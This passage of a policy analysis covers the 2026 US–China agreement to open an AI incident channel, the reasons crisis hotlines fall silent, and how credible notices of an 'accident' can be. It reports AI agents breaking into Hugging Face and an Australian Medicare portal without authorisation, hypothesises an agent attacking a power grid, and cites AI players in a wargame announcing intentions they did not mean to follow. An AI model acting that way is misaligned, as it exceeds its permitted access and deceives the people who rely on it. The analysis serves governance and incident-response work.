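China's engineers could compare the times and addresses with their own records, which would give the notice some credibility. They could not check the third line, about the government's own role, although Chinese leaders would probably read it first. A strict ban on attribution might remove that line. Elmgren and Koh's rule makes more sense if it bars accusations against others but lets a government describe its own role. Officials would also have to avoid giving a firmer denial than they could support, because if an agency turned out to have helped with the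 test, Beijing would have good reason to distrust the next notice.

The objection about secrets is hardest to answer in the case of the software flaw. Shoker and colleagues report that other industries protect shared information with anonymous data, encryption, access controls, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties. Anonymity would not last long, because few companies could have built the agent. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers but does not stop the recipient from misusing the flaw. A third party could help more. Washington could give the details to the software's manufacturer, which could prepare a fix for everyone while China's engineers shut off the affected part of the network.

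Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry technical facts and to give neither side an advantage. These two principles conflict for this flaw because the fact that would best protect the grid would also help an attacker. The drafters of the procedures would have to decide beforehand who may release such details, because two hours is too short for the agencies to settle the question.

The timetable is also optimistic. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack until a week later. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a domestic remedy, with named contacts at AI companies and a government agency, and 24-hour emergency telephone lines like those of the US nuclear regulator. It recognises that a company may need time to decide whether an event qualifies, while the government may need to know immediately. Washington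 could resolve this by accepting incomplete first reports from companies, much as the notice above asks Beijing to accept one from Washington.

Beijing would also have secrets to protect, because confirming that the agent had entered the grid would show Washington where the grid was vulnerable. The easiest first reply would be to confirm only that the message had arrived, as OSCE contacts practise doing.

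## 2026: The United States and China agree to open an AI incident channel

In late September 2026 the United States and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their presidents had revived the AI talks in May after a two-year gap, and the American side had proposed the channel to a Chinese vice premier less than a week before the announcement. By 5 December neither government had said publicly that the channel was open or named the office that would answer messages.

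### Why the talks resumed

In the spring of 2026, American officials worried about AI models that are good at breaking into computer systems, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump" in ability and expected OpenAI and Google to follow with similar models. His department was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

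President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* took the American position from two television interviews, which did not quite match. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors". Trump said he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other".

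Bessent had picked the easier subject, rules for guarding AI models, much as Washington and Moscow had picked ransomware for their 2021 talks. Such rules would not give the two countries a way to explain an accident, and Bessent did not promise an emergency line in May. He also doubted that the talks would have happened if China had been ahead in AI. He said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", which Chinese officials were unlikely to see as an offer between equals.

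Chinese opinion appeared to have shifted since 2024, when American participants in the Geneva talks came away thinking that their counterparts regarded runaway AI as an academic worry. Before the September summit, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in Foreign Policy magazine that a sustained dialogue was a strategic necessity. She noted that the heads of two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had recently begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluations. Their statements are better evidence of what Chinese engineers think than of what officials think, though officials depend on engineers for advice.

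Events over the summer made the subject more urgent and the politics more difficult. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation "groundless". The two governments had been planning since at least July to discuss AI before Xi arrived in Washington, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026), and the accusation did not stop them.

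### Bessent's proposal in New York

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He described this as a communication channel rather than a treaty and said it would bring "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, but he did not explain how it would work.

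Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua's official account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges".

Greer said that the two sides had kept controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the discussion. The Americans had taken the same position before the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese officials raised the controls anyway. This time Beijing agreed within a week to open a channel, with no public concession on chips. It may have agreed partly because the proposal required little and partly because both leaders wanted a successful summit. At the summit, they also extended their trade truce by two months and confirmed plans to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction.

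The choice of negotiators probably helped too, since Bessent and He were already negotiating tariffs and could settle the AI item along with the rest. But neither man's usual work involves tracing a runaway program, and the channel may suffer if the trade package it began in collapses.

Two analysts whom Lim and Kok interviewed disagreed about whether trust has to come first. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, thought the channel could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises, and that it did not require "strategic mutual trust", only an admission that both countries were vulnerable. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expected substance "only after mutual trust is built". Sun is right about setting up the channel, because two governments that distrust each other can still exchange telephone numbers and test them. Chen's point applies later,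 when one government has to decide whether to believe the other's notice that an attack was an accident.

### What the two governments announced

Xi's state visit ended on Friday 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late that night, and China's State Council published its text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both.

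| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
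| The channel | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that the negotiators must have worked from a common draft. After Geneva, by contrast, each government wrote its own summary and published its own complaint.

The most visible difference is in what the two sides call the technology. Berkowitz reported that, according to the White House, they had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese government used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's first bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). This changes nothing for now, because the Trump administration applies its term to all AI. It could matter if the channel's procedures used "super intelligence", which ordinarily means a system far more capable than people. An official who did not want to report an incident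 could then argue that a fairly simple agent that had cut off a city's electricity did not qualify.

The difference over dates is smaller. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange, so both apparently counted the New York talks as the first. That explains why the White House could write that the dialogue already existed. Neither government said the channel already existed, because they had only agreed to establish it.

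Neither text mentions loss of control. Xi came closest to naming a danger when he told Trump during the visit that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Both terms describe harm that people are responsible for, but the hardest notice to send or believe would be one about an AI agent that attacked without anyone telling it to.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A line for exchanging warnings between two governments falls well short of global governance. But he might object to joint investigations or binding deadlines for replies, the additions that would make the channel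 more demanding than its predecessors.

### What the agreement leaves open

Bessent's proposal of 20 September covered incidents that amount to national security events. The announcement five days later covered "incidents" without defining them. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a nation's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That wording works well if an agent escapes from an American laboratory, because the American government is the one that can find out what happened. It works badly for models that anyone can download, which include many of China's best. If a gang in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the incident would involve China's model, but the Chinese government might know less about it than the hospital did.

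The Treasury negotiated the channel for the United States, but neither government has said who will run it. For China, a vice premier responsible for the economy handled the talks in New York, while the foreign ministry had led the delegation to Geneva. Before the summit, Sun listed what was missing: named contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Japan's Nikkei newspaper had reported that Washington would ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the announced texts contain no such request.

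Bessent said in November that the channel would let either country alert the other "promptly", but that concerns only the sender. Nobody has announced a deadline for the recipient to confirm receipt or reply, though even the Defense Telephone Link has a 24-hour limit.

Neither government has promised to investigate an incident, send a follow-up message when it knows more, or review afterwards what went wrong. The dialogue's purpose is broad enough to include such reviews, but the two governments would have to put them on the agenda.

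Such gaps are normal in a summit announcement, and officials may fill them later. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for limiting the dialogue to an exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls or access to American models. That makes sense for the dialogue, because experts can compare ways of testing a model without first agreeing on what an incident is. A channel requires more agreement at the start, because each government must know where to send a warning. At minimum, it would need one office in each capital with someone on duty at night, and a promise to confirm receipt. The two governments could then test the line while they debated definitions.

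Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism was "easily within reach" (their paraphrase) as a confidence-building measure. He was less sure that anyone would use it well, and he expected it to do little to slow the competition. The agreement was never meant to slow the competition, so his doubt about use is the more serious criticism, and no announcement could have resolved it.

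### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent discussed the dialogue again on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said in his prepared remarks that it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Neither government has stated the purpose of a crisis channel more clearly. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, which the September texts had not mentioned.

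Press accounts of the speech differ slightly on the channel's status. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that Bessent said the two sides "had agreed to establish" it. Newsroom America's summary lists it among several things the two sides expected to do. In both accounts, the channel was still only planned more than six weeks after the summit. Bessent said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue.

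Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention the dialogue or the channel, but Xi said the key was now to carry out what the two presidents had already agreed, which would presumably include the channel.

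American statements added little about incidents. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise goes further than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither would help anyone report an accident.

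As of 5 December 2026, there is no public evidence that the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting of officials. Officials may have met without announcing it. The governments may instead regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, and Bessent's remark beforehand is consistent with that. Or the meeting may have been delayed, as the military memorandum promised at the same summit appears to have been.

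Neither government has announced that the channel is working. Governments keep the contents of crisis messages secret, but they have usually publicised new lines. The Shenzhen meeting would have been an easy occasion to announce this one, so the channel had probably not opened by then. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Australian portal

Governments cannot use a hotline to report an AI incident they don't know about, as a breach in Australia shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, as ChinaTechNews mentions in its report on the summit. The portal held data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September.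 The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia is a close American ally. Its officials can telephone their counterparts in Washington at any time, and neither government has reason to suspect the other of attacking its health system. None of this helped, because OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, had not told the Australian government. A dedicated AI hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have helped during those months either, unless OpenAI had told the US government and the US government had decided to pass the information on.

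The second condition probably would not have held. A breach with minor effects would probably not have counted as a national security event, the standard that Bessent proposed to He, and it would also have fallen below the threshold in Elmgren and Koh's design. Yet the prime minister clearly thought that his government should have known about it. Governments tend to want a lower threshold for the incidents they hear about than for those they must report.

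Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese health agency. Its technicians might have found the intrusion themselves, traced it to an American company, and waited for an explanation. If Washington had sent a notice three months later, Beijing would have had to decide whether the Americans had not known about the intrusion or had been hiding something. Ignorance is easy to believe in the Australian case, but Chinese officials would have had less reason to believe it. A working channel would have made the silence look worse, because Washington could no longer say it had no way to get in touch.

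A lower grade of notice for near misses would help with such cases, but the company would still have to report the breach first.

### What companies have to report at home

In the United States, the clearest duties to report AI incidents come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

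Under either deadline, news of the Australian breach would have arrived well before September if the clock had started in June and the breach had qualified. The second condition is harder to meet. As signed in 2025, the California law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. An agent that enters a foreign government's portal and hurts nobody would often fall outside both categories. Legislators wrote the law to protect the public from catastrophes rather than to keep foreign governments informed.

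The reports also go to the wrong place for this purpose. California's go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the federal government but does not have to. A diplomat in Washington who wanted to warn Beijing might therefore depend on a state official in Sacramento to forward the report. And 72 hours would be far too long in a case like the power-grid attack described at the start.

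The Trump administration has relied on AI companies to cooperate. Bessent said in May that everything the leading companies did with the government on safety had been "voluntary", and he praised them as "very good partners". Such companies may well call the Treasury or the White House sooner than any law requires. But they may also hesitate to report an incident that would embarrass them, as an escaped agent almost certainly would.

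China's 2025 national emergency plan covers AI security incidents, but it mainly sets out how the authorities respond. The Cyberspace Administration's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set firmer deadlines for companies. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours.

These deadlines are much shorter than the American ones, but they apply chiefly to the organisation whose network has suffered the incident, while the American state laws apply to the developer of the model. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could know about the damage within an hour, but Washington might wait days to learn the cause. If a Chinese developer's agent attacked a network abroad, the developer might have suffered no incident on its own systems, and it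 is unclear whether the cybersecurity rules would require it to tell anyone.

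## Why crisis lines go quiet

When Beijing doesn't answer an American call, broken equipment is seldom the reason, because test calls and holiday greetings got through. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Knickmeyer that the two countries disagree about the value and purpose of military hotlines. Old technology does cause some trouble, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) reports that many secure systems are so outdated that senior leaders text each other on commercial apps.

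The other explanations concern people and politics. Each implies something different about how long a silence would last and what would end it, so the known cases can help distinguish between them.

### Punishment and signalling

A government can show displeasure by refusing to talk. In Senate testimony in February 2023, Ratner accused Beijing of closing and reopening channels for this purpose. The Chinese military scholar Yao Yunzhu, quoted by Crisis Group, called cancelling meetings "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool".

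Silence can also keep up pressure. Kevin Chen writes in *A Crisis in Communication* (2023), a commentary for RSIS in Singapore, that a 2020 Chinese military text suggests exploiting unavoidable crises for political ends. An official who takes a call early may then seem to have given in. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, discusses two Chinese scholars who consider the 1995–96 missile exercises near Taiwan successful crisis management. One of them, Zhang Tuosheng, describes the approach as "fighting without breaking". An early call that reassured Washington would have defeated the purpose. Wuthnow doubts, however, that civilian scholars speak for senior officers.

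If Beijing stays silent to send a signal, the silence should follow an act it resents, come with a public reason and end when relations improve. The dialogues it cancelled in August 2022, the call it declined after the balloon was shot down and Dong's refusal to meet Austin in November 2024 fit that pattern. The first hours after the Hainan collision don't, because nobody explained why the US embassy couldn't reach Chinese officials, and the foreign ministry summoned the ambassador that same evening.

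Beijing also talks when it wants information. General Li stayed on the line with Milley for over an hour in January 2021, and Chen thinks he took the call largely because Beijing was unsure where American politics was heading. Chinese experts told Crisis Group that their government would pick up in a "real crisis". This is plausible, and it makes the balloon incident a poor guide to how Beijing would act if China's own power grid were failing. But leaders may not recognize a real crisis in the first hours of an AI incident.

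Washington has also contributed to some silences. Austin had no contact with a Chinese counterpart until April 2022, partly because the Pentagon wanted him to speak to General Xu Qiliang, who outranked the defence minister. Beijing had already asked for Austin to speak to the minister, and took the American demand as a slight.

### Officials who have to wait for their leaders

According to Crisis Group, even senior Chinese officials may not decide for themselves whether to talk to their American counterparts. An office of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, must first approve a request on the Defense Telephone Link. Until the leadership has chosen a response, officials can listen but have little to offer. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, Victor Cha of CSIS adds a motive for delay, saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants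 to take bad news to the top.

This kind of silence should last hours or days and end once the leaders have decided. The Hainan case fits well, since the few officials who answered the embassy in the first twelve hours gave no information. Sedney's account also fits, since he describes staff who promised to call back when their leadership was ready.

The balloon call fits this explanation less well, because the defence ministry gave a political reason for declining it. Both explanations could be true if officials waited for instructions and were then told to refuse. The Pentagon has not said when the refusal came, but the timing would help to separate the two, since a refusal within an hour would mean that someone with authority had decided at once.

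Centralised decision-making is a problem in the United States as well as in China. In 2016 the White House waited for US intelligence agencies to agree on Russia's role before it used the cyber channel. Unlike his Chinese counterpart, however, an American defence secretary can usually talk by telephone while waiting for a decision.

### The Chinese argument against a safe line

American officials tend to assume that both countries gain from a reliable line, but many Chinese writers disagree. Tsinghua CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* notes that most encounters between the two militaries take place near China. It argues that, from Beijing's point of view, a code of conduct for these encounters would be "like giving seat belts to speeders". Such a code would let Washington manage the risks of operations that China wants it to stop.

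Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, made a similar complaint in March 2023, a month after the balloon incident, saying that American talk of "establishing guardrails" simply meant that China should not respond, in words or action, when slandered or attacked, according to China Daily (2023). A Chinese analyst told Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." China Daily reported that after the 2026 maritime talks, the Chinese navy agreed that communication helps avoid miscalculation but again opposed American "close-in reconnaissance".

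Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, meaning that people insured against a loss take less care to avoid it. If a phone call reliably ends an incident, Washington has less to lose from each risky flight. Some American specialists accept that Beijing reasons this way. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous". Mark Redden and Phillip Saunders, in a 2012 study for INSS, a US military research institute, concluded that China harassed surveillance ships and planes to make surveillance more burdensome and risky.

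Chinese opinion is divided, though. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University has called for guardrails and for channels that reduce misunderstandings (Caixin Global, 2024). In *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management*, Hu (2022) calls the Defense Telephone Link "form over substance" but expects it to become indispensable as military competition grows.

The seat-belt argument explains Beijing's coolness towards rules for encounters better than it explains unanswered calls. Refusing to talk after two aircraft collide cannot prevent the flight that caused the collision. It might discourage later flights, but there is little evidence that it does. President Bush stopped reconnaissance near China after the Hainan collision, according to ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*, but the flights resumed later the same year. The argument also applies mainly to the United States, yet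 the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) finds that few of China's formal crisis mechanisms with other countries in the region have proved reliable either.

Beijing's interests may also change as its forces operate further from home. Crisis Group expects China to want more predictable encounters off its neighbours' coasts, where others would consider its ships too close.

For AI, the argument depends on whose systems escape. If most escaped agents came from American companies, Beijing could see an incident channel as a way for those companies to keep running dangerous tests and apologise afterwards. A company is unlikely to take more risks because a diplomat can explain them, but its government might be slower to regulate it. Chinese companies build agents too, so either country could be the one creating the danger. That makes an AI channel easier to defend in Beijing than one for patrols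 along the Chinese coast.

### Admitting fault and revealing secrets

Crisis Group suggests that Chinese officials may see calling first as accepting responsibility, and so expect the other side to call whenever they regard China as the victim. If both governments feel wronged, each waits for the other. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* describes a similar difficulty in signaling willingness to compromise without appearing weak.

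If this explanation is right, the government that caused an incident should be the slowest to speak. The balloon incident fits, since American diplomats who asked about it got no reply at first. But Chen thinks Beijing was silent because it didn't consider the matter important.

A Soviet case points the other way. On 28 December 1984, Moscow reportedly used the hotline to warn Washington about a missile it had launched by mistake. The missile seemed to be heading for Hamburg but crashed in Finland. *Call me maybe*, a review of the evidence on hotlines for Founders Pledge, cautions that historians have little evidence to work with. If the story is true, Moscow had good reason to confess, because NATO might otherwise have taken the missile for an attack. Governments probably report an accident when they fear a misreading more than embarrassment. If so, they would stay silent about minor AI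 incidents, which are the safest ones for building a habit of honest reporting.

No government has publicly given secrecy as its reason for refusing a call, so there is little evidence for that motive. Secrecy is likely to matter more for AI than for ships, because a navy can usually see where the other side's ships are.

### Not yet knowing what happened

Officials may also have nothing reliable to say. Beijing had five conflicting reports from Hainan in 2001, and a guess would have been worse than a delay. During the same crisis, the US Pacific Command published its first statement before it knew all the facts, and the Chinese scholar Wu thinks this made quiet diplomacy impossible for Beijing.

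Ordinary silence can look like concealment, as it did in a 2020 exercise that Crisis Group describes. American and Chinese experts acted out a crisis in which Chinese forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane during a live-fire drill. The organisers told only the Chinese team that the shootdown was an accident. The Chinese players gave few details in the first call, so the Americans thought they were hiding something and began to wonder whether China had fired on purpose. The Chinese players had assumed that the Americans already knew the cause, and said it was an accident only when the Americans asked them directly.

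If a crisis line goes quiet because the facts aren't known, the silence should end soon after they are. With AI, the facts may not be known until months later, as in the Australian case.

### Why officials may not believe the message

Officials have less reason to speak if they expect the other side not to believe them. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials repeatedly and accurately warned their Chinese counterparts about the Russian troop build-up. The Chinese were sceptical and thought Washington was trying to turn them against Moscow, according to a news report that Crisis Group cites.

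AI may make such doubts worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it somewhat likely that AI-generated disinformation will make crises harder to calm, although better early-warning tools could offset the damage. Shoker and colleagues point out that a third power might have reasons to exploit crisis communication between two others. A false message from such a power would also give officials reason to doubt later genuine messages.

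This example uses invented numbers to show how much evidence a claim of "accident" provides. Suppose a government has suffered a cyber incident and thinks there is a 30% chance that it was a deliberate attack. In 1,000 such incidents, 300 would be attacks and 700 accidents. The table shows how the chance of an attack changes depending on what the other government does.

| What the other government does | After 700 accidents | After 300 attacks | Chance that it was an attack |
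|---|---|---|---|
| Says "accident", with no evidence required | 665 (95%) | 240 (80%) | 240 of 905, or 27% |
| Sends evidence that few attackers could fake | 665 (95%) | 30 (10%) | 30 of 695, or 4% |
| Stays silent when such evidence is expected | 35 (5%) | 270 (90%) | 270 of 305, or 89% |
| Stays silent, in a world where 60% of those who cause accidents do so for political reasons | 420 (60%) | 270 (90%) | 270 of 690, or 39% |

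In the first row, 95% of governments that had caused an incident by accident would say it was an accident, which makes 665 true messages. But 80% of attackers would say the same, which adds 240 false ones. The recipient cannot tell them apart. Since 240 of the 905 messages come from attackers, receiving one lowers the chance that the incident was an attack only from 30% to 27%, and a perfectly reliable telephone line would not improve this figure.

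Now suppose the recipient believes a claim only if it comes with evidence, such as activity logs that match its own records, and that only 10% of attackers could fake this evidence. The number of false messages drops from 240 to 30, and the chance of an attack when a message does arrive with evidence falls to 4%. But 270 of the 300 attackers would fail to send evidence, compared with only 35 of the 700 governments that caused an accident, so a recipient who hears nothing should put the chance of an attack at 89%.

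The last row adds politics by assuming that 60% of governments stay silent after causing an accident because they are angry or embarrassed, or because their leaders have forbidden contact. Silence then raises the chance that the incident was an attack only to 39%, so the recipient learns little from it. Although most governments that caused an accident would never send evidence, it would still help when it came. With 280 true messages and 30 false ones, receiving one would put the chance of an attack at about 10%.

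Routine use of a crisis line is valuable if governments regularly report things that embarrass them. If a government had a record of promptly reporting small failures, other governments could learn more from both its notices and its silence.

The same habit is dangerous because a recipient who has learned to expect a report may take silence for guilt when the other government simply doesn't know that a company's agent has escaped. A short holding message, such as "We have your question and are investigating," can prevent this. An attacker would send it too, so it isn't evidence either way. But if every government always sent one, the recipient's estimate of guilt would stay at 30% rather than jump to 89%, and the recipient would have a reason to wait.

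The result also depends on how well attackers can forge evidence and how much the governments distrust each other. If half of all attackers could fake the logs, the chance of an attack after a message with evidence would be 18% rather than 4%. If instead the recipient had initially put the chance of an attack at 60% rather than 30%, it would be 14% after the message. Real officials don't have these percentages, and attackers will put more effort into faking the kinds of evidence that others believe.

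### Two comparisons: Korea and South Asia

North Korea has cut its lines to South Korea many times. It stopped answering in February 2016, when Seoul closed a joint industrial park, and resumed in January 2018, shortly before the Winter Olympics in the South. It cut the lines in June 2020 over leaflets that activists had sent across the border. It restored them in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later because of American–South Korean military exercises, and resumed in October. It stopped answering again in April 2023.

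The punishment explanation fits these cases better than any other. The breaks followed acts or policies that Pyongyang resented, which it often named. The two Koreas had also made routine calls every day while the lines were open, so a lack of practice cannot be the cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2024) holds that the Korean lines continue to show the value of hotlines. That overstates the case, given how often one side has switched them off. The daily calls did, however, let South Korean officials notice each break within hours and know that it was a decision rather than a fault.

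A second channel can keep working when the main one doesn't. In the summer of 2023, North Korean officers eventually responded to the American-led UN Command about an American soldier who had run across the border, even though they had stopped answering South Korea.

The military hotline between India and Pakistan has worked better in war than in peace. It connects the two officers who direct military operations, who normally have scheduled contact every week. On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes, the Pakistani officer called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Both men could give orders to their forces, and both governments were ready to stop. The United States said it had brokered the truce, which India denied. Either way, the officers probably carried out a decision their leaders had already made.

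India quickly pointed out that Pakistan had placed the call. This supports the idea that calling first can look like weakness, but the call also shows that a government will accept the embarrassment when the alternative is bad enough.

Three years earlier, in March 2022, India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. According to *Call me maybe*, Pakistan prepared to strike back and the hotline reportedly went unused. India publicly admitted the accident two days later. This is the case that resembles an AI incident, because only one side could explain what had happened. The line existed and the officers were used to it, so the problem was either establishing the facts or getting permission to admit them, though the public evidence does not show which.

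### Experiments and data

No published wargame or survey experiment appears to have tested whether a hotline makes escalation less likely. *Call me maybe* reported no known wargame of this kind and proposed one. Researchers would put teams into the same nuclear crisis, give a randomly chosen half a working channel and tell the others that theirs had failed. With enough repetitions, a difference in outcomes would be evidence of the channel's effect. To study the problem of lines going quiet, it would be more useful to give every team a line and vary whether the other side answers and whether it sends evidence the players can check.

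The most relevant studies were designed to answer other questions. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players to test three hypotheses about how emerging technologies affect nuclear stability. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and found that they announced intentions they did not mean to follow. That is a reason not to let such systems draft crisis messages unsupervised, but it is little evidence of how human officials behave. The 2020 exercise with the downed plane did concern crisis communication, but it had only one pair of teams and no comparison group, so it illustrates a misunderstanding without showing how common such misunderstandings are.

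Historical data are scarce too. *Call me maybe* sorted the declassified hotline messages between Washington and Moscow during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. It counted 85.7% as crisis management, 4.8% as threats or escalation, and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. These percentages would fit a set of 21 messages, 18 of them crisis management. The figures describe the senders' aims in one war, and nobody knows what would have happened without the line.

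The Pentagon reported two high-level calls on the US–Chinese defence line in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020. Use therefore grew while relations got worse, which counts against the view that Beijing always goes silent when it is angry. But the figures cover only calls that took place, not requests, so they cannot show how often either side refused.

### Failures make news

The known cases are not a fair sample, because both governments usually have reasons to keep a successful call quiet. The Pentagon announced within days that Beijing had declined Austin's call, but the public learned of Milley's calls only because two journalists wrote a book. Chad Sbragia, a former Pentagon official, later told Crisis Group that Chinese officials had described the American reassurances of October 2020 as extremely important.

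A few hours before President Biden left Washington for his secret trip to Kyiv in February 2023, the United States told Moscow he was going. The White House later disclosed that it had given notice but refused to describe the message. If the message had stayed secret, nobody outside the two governments would have counted it as a success.

Suppose that over ten years a government answers 15 of 20 urgent calls and refuses the other five. If all five refusals become public but only three of the answered calls do, outsiders see five failures in eight attempts. They would conclude that the line usually fails, although it worked three times out of four.

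Governments can also hide failures and advertise successes. An official who wants a new hotline has a reason to exaggerate the old one's silence, while one who wants credit for a summit may understate it. People also misremember events. Green recalls that President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang after the Hainan collision, but Crisis Group reports that neither side used the presidential hotline. Bush may have tried other lines, or the story may have become exaggerated over the years. Historians cannot settle such questions because neither government has published a full list of its calls.

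Despite the bias, the failures after the Belgrade embassy bombing, the Hainan aircraft collision and the balloon shootdown show that Beijing may refuse or ignore an American call at a tense moment, though not how often it will.

### Which remedies fit which causes

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* matches remedies to different kinds of failure in crisis lines between nuclear powers, from deepfakes to a refusal to respond. The same approach works for an AI crisis hotline.

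| Cause of silence | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment or signalling | Written notices that arrive without the recipient's consent, and a technical contact separate from the ministers' line | The recipient can still refuse to reply |
| No authority to speak | Standing permission for duty officers to confirm receipt and pass on basic facts | Leaders can withdraw the permission |
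| Fear of encouraging provocation | Equal duties for both sides, and regular talks about the conduct that causes incidents | Neither side has to change its conduct |
| Fear of admitting fault | A fixed list of events that require a notice, and wording that leaves blame open | Officials can dispute whether an event is on the list |
| Fear of revealing secrets | Advance agreement on which technical details to send | The most useful detail may also be the most dangerous |
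| Not knowing | A holding message, a time for the next update, and duties for companies to report to their governments | Some incidents stay hidden for weeks |
| Disbelief | Evidence that the recipient can check, and a record of honest reports | A skilled attacker may forge the evidence |

A list of reportable events helps because, if the two governments have agreed to report every stolen model, reporting one is routine rather than an admission of fault. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) suggests a way to prepare such a list. It varied facts about its test cases, such as the number of countries affected or the availability of the developer's data, to find the point at which the classification would change. American and Chinese officials could do the same with invented cases before they have to discuss a real one.

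Crisis Group proposes cutting the Defense Telephone Link's reply time from 24 hours to 12, which would help only if officials are slow because they have no deadline. It also recommends joint crisis simulations, partly because they would make each government clarify its own procedures. Simulations would help more if officials are slow because they lack authority, since a simulation immediately shows whose approval each official needs.

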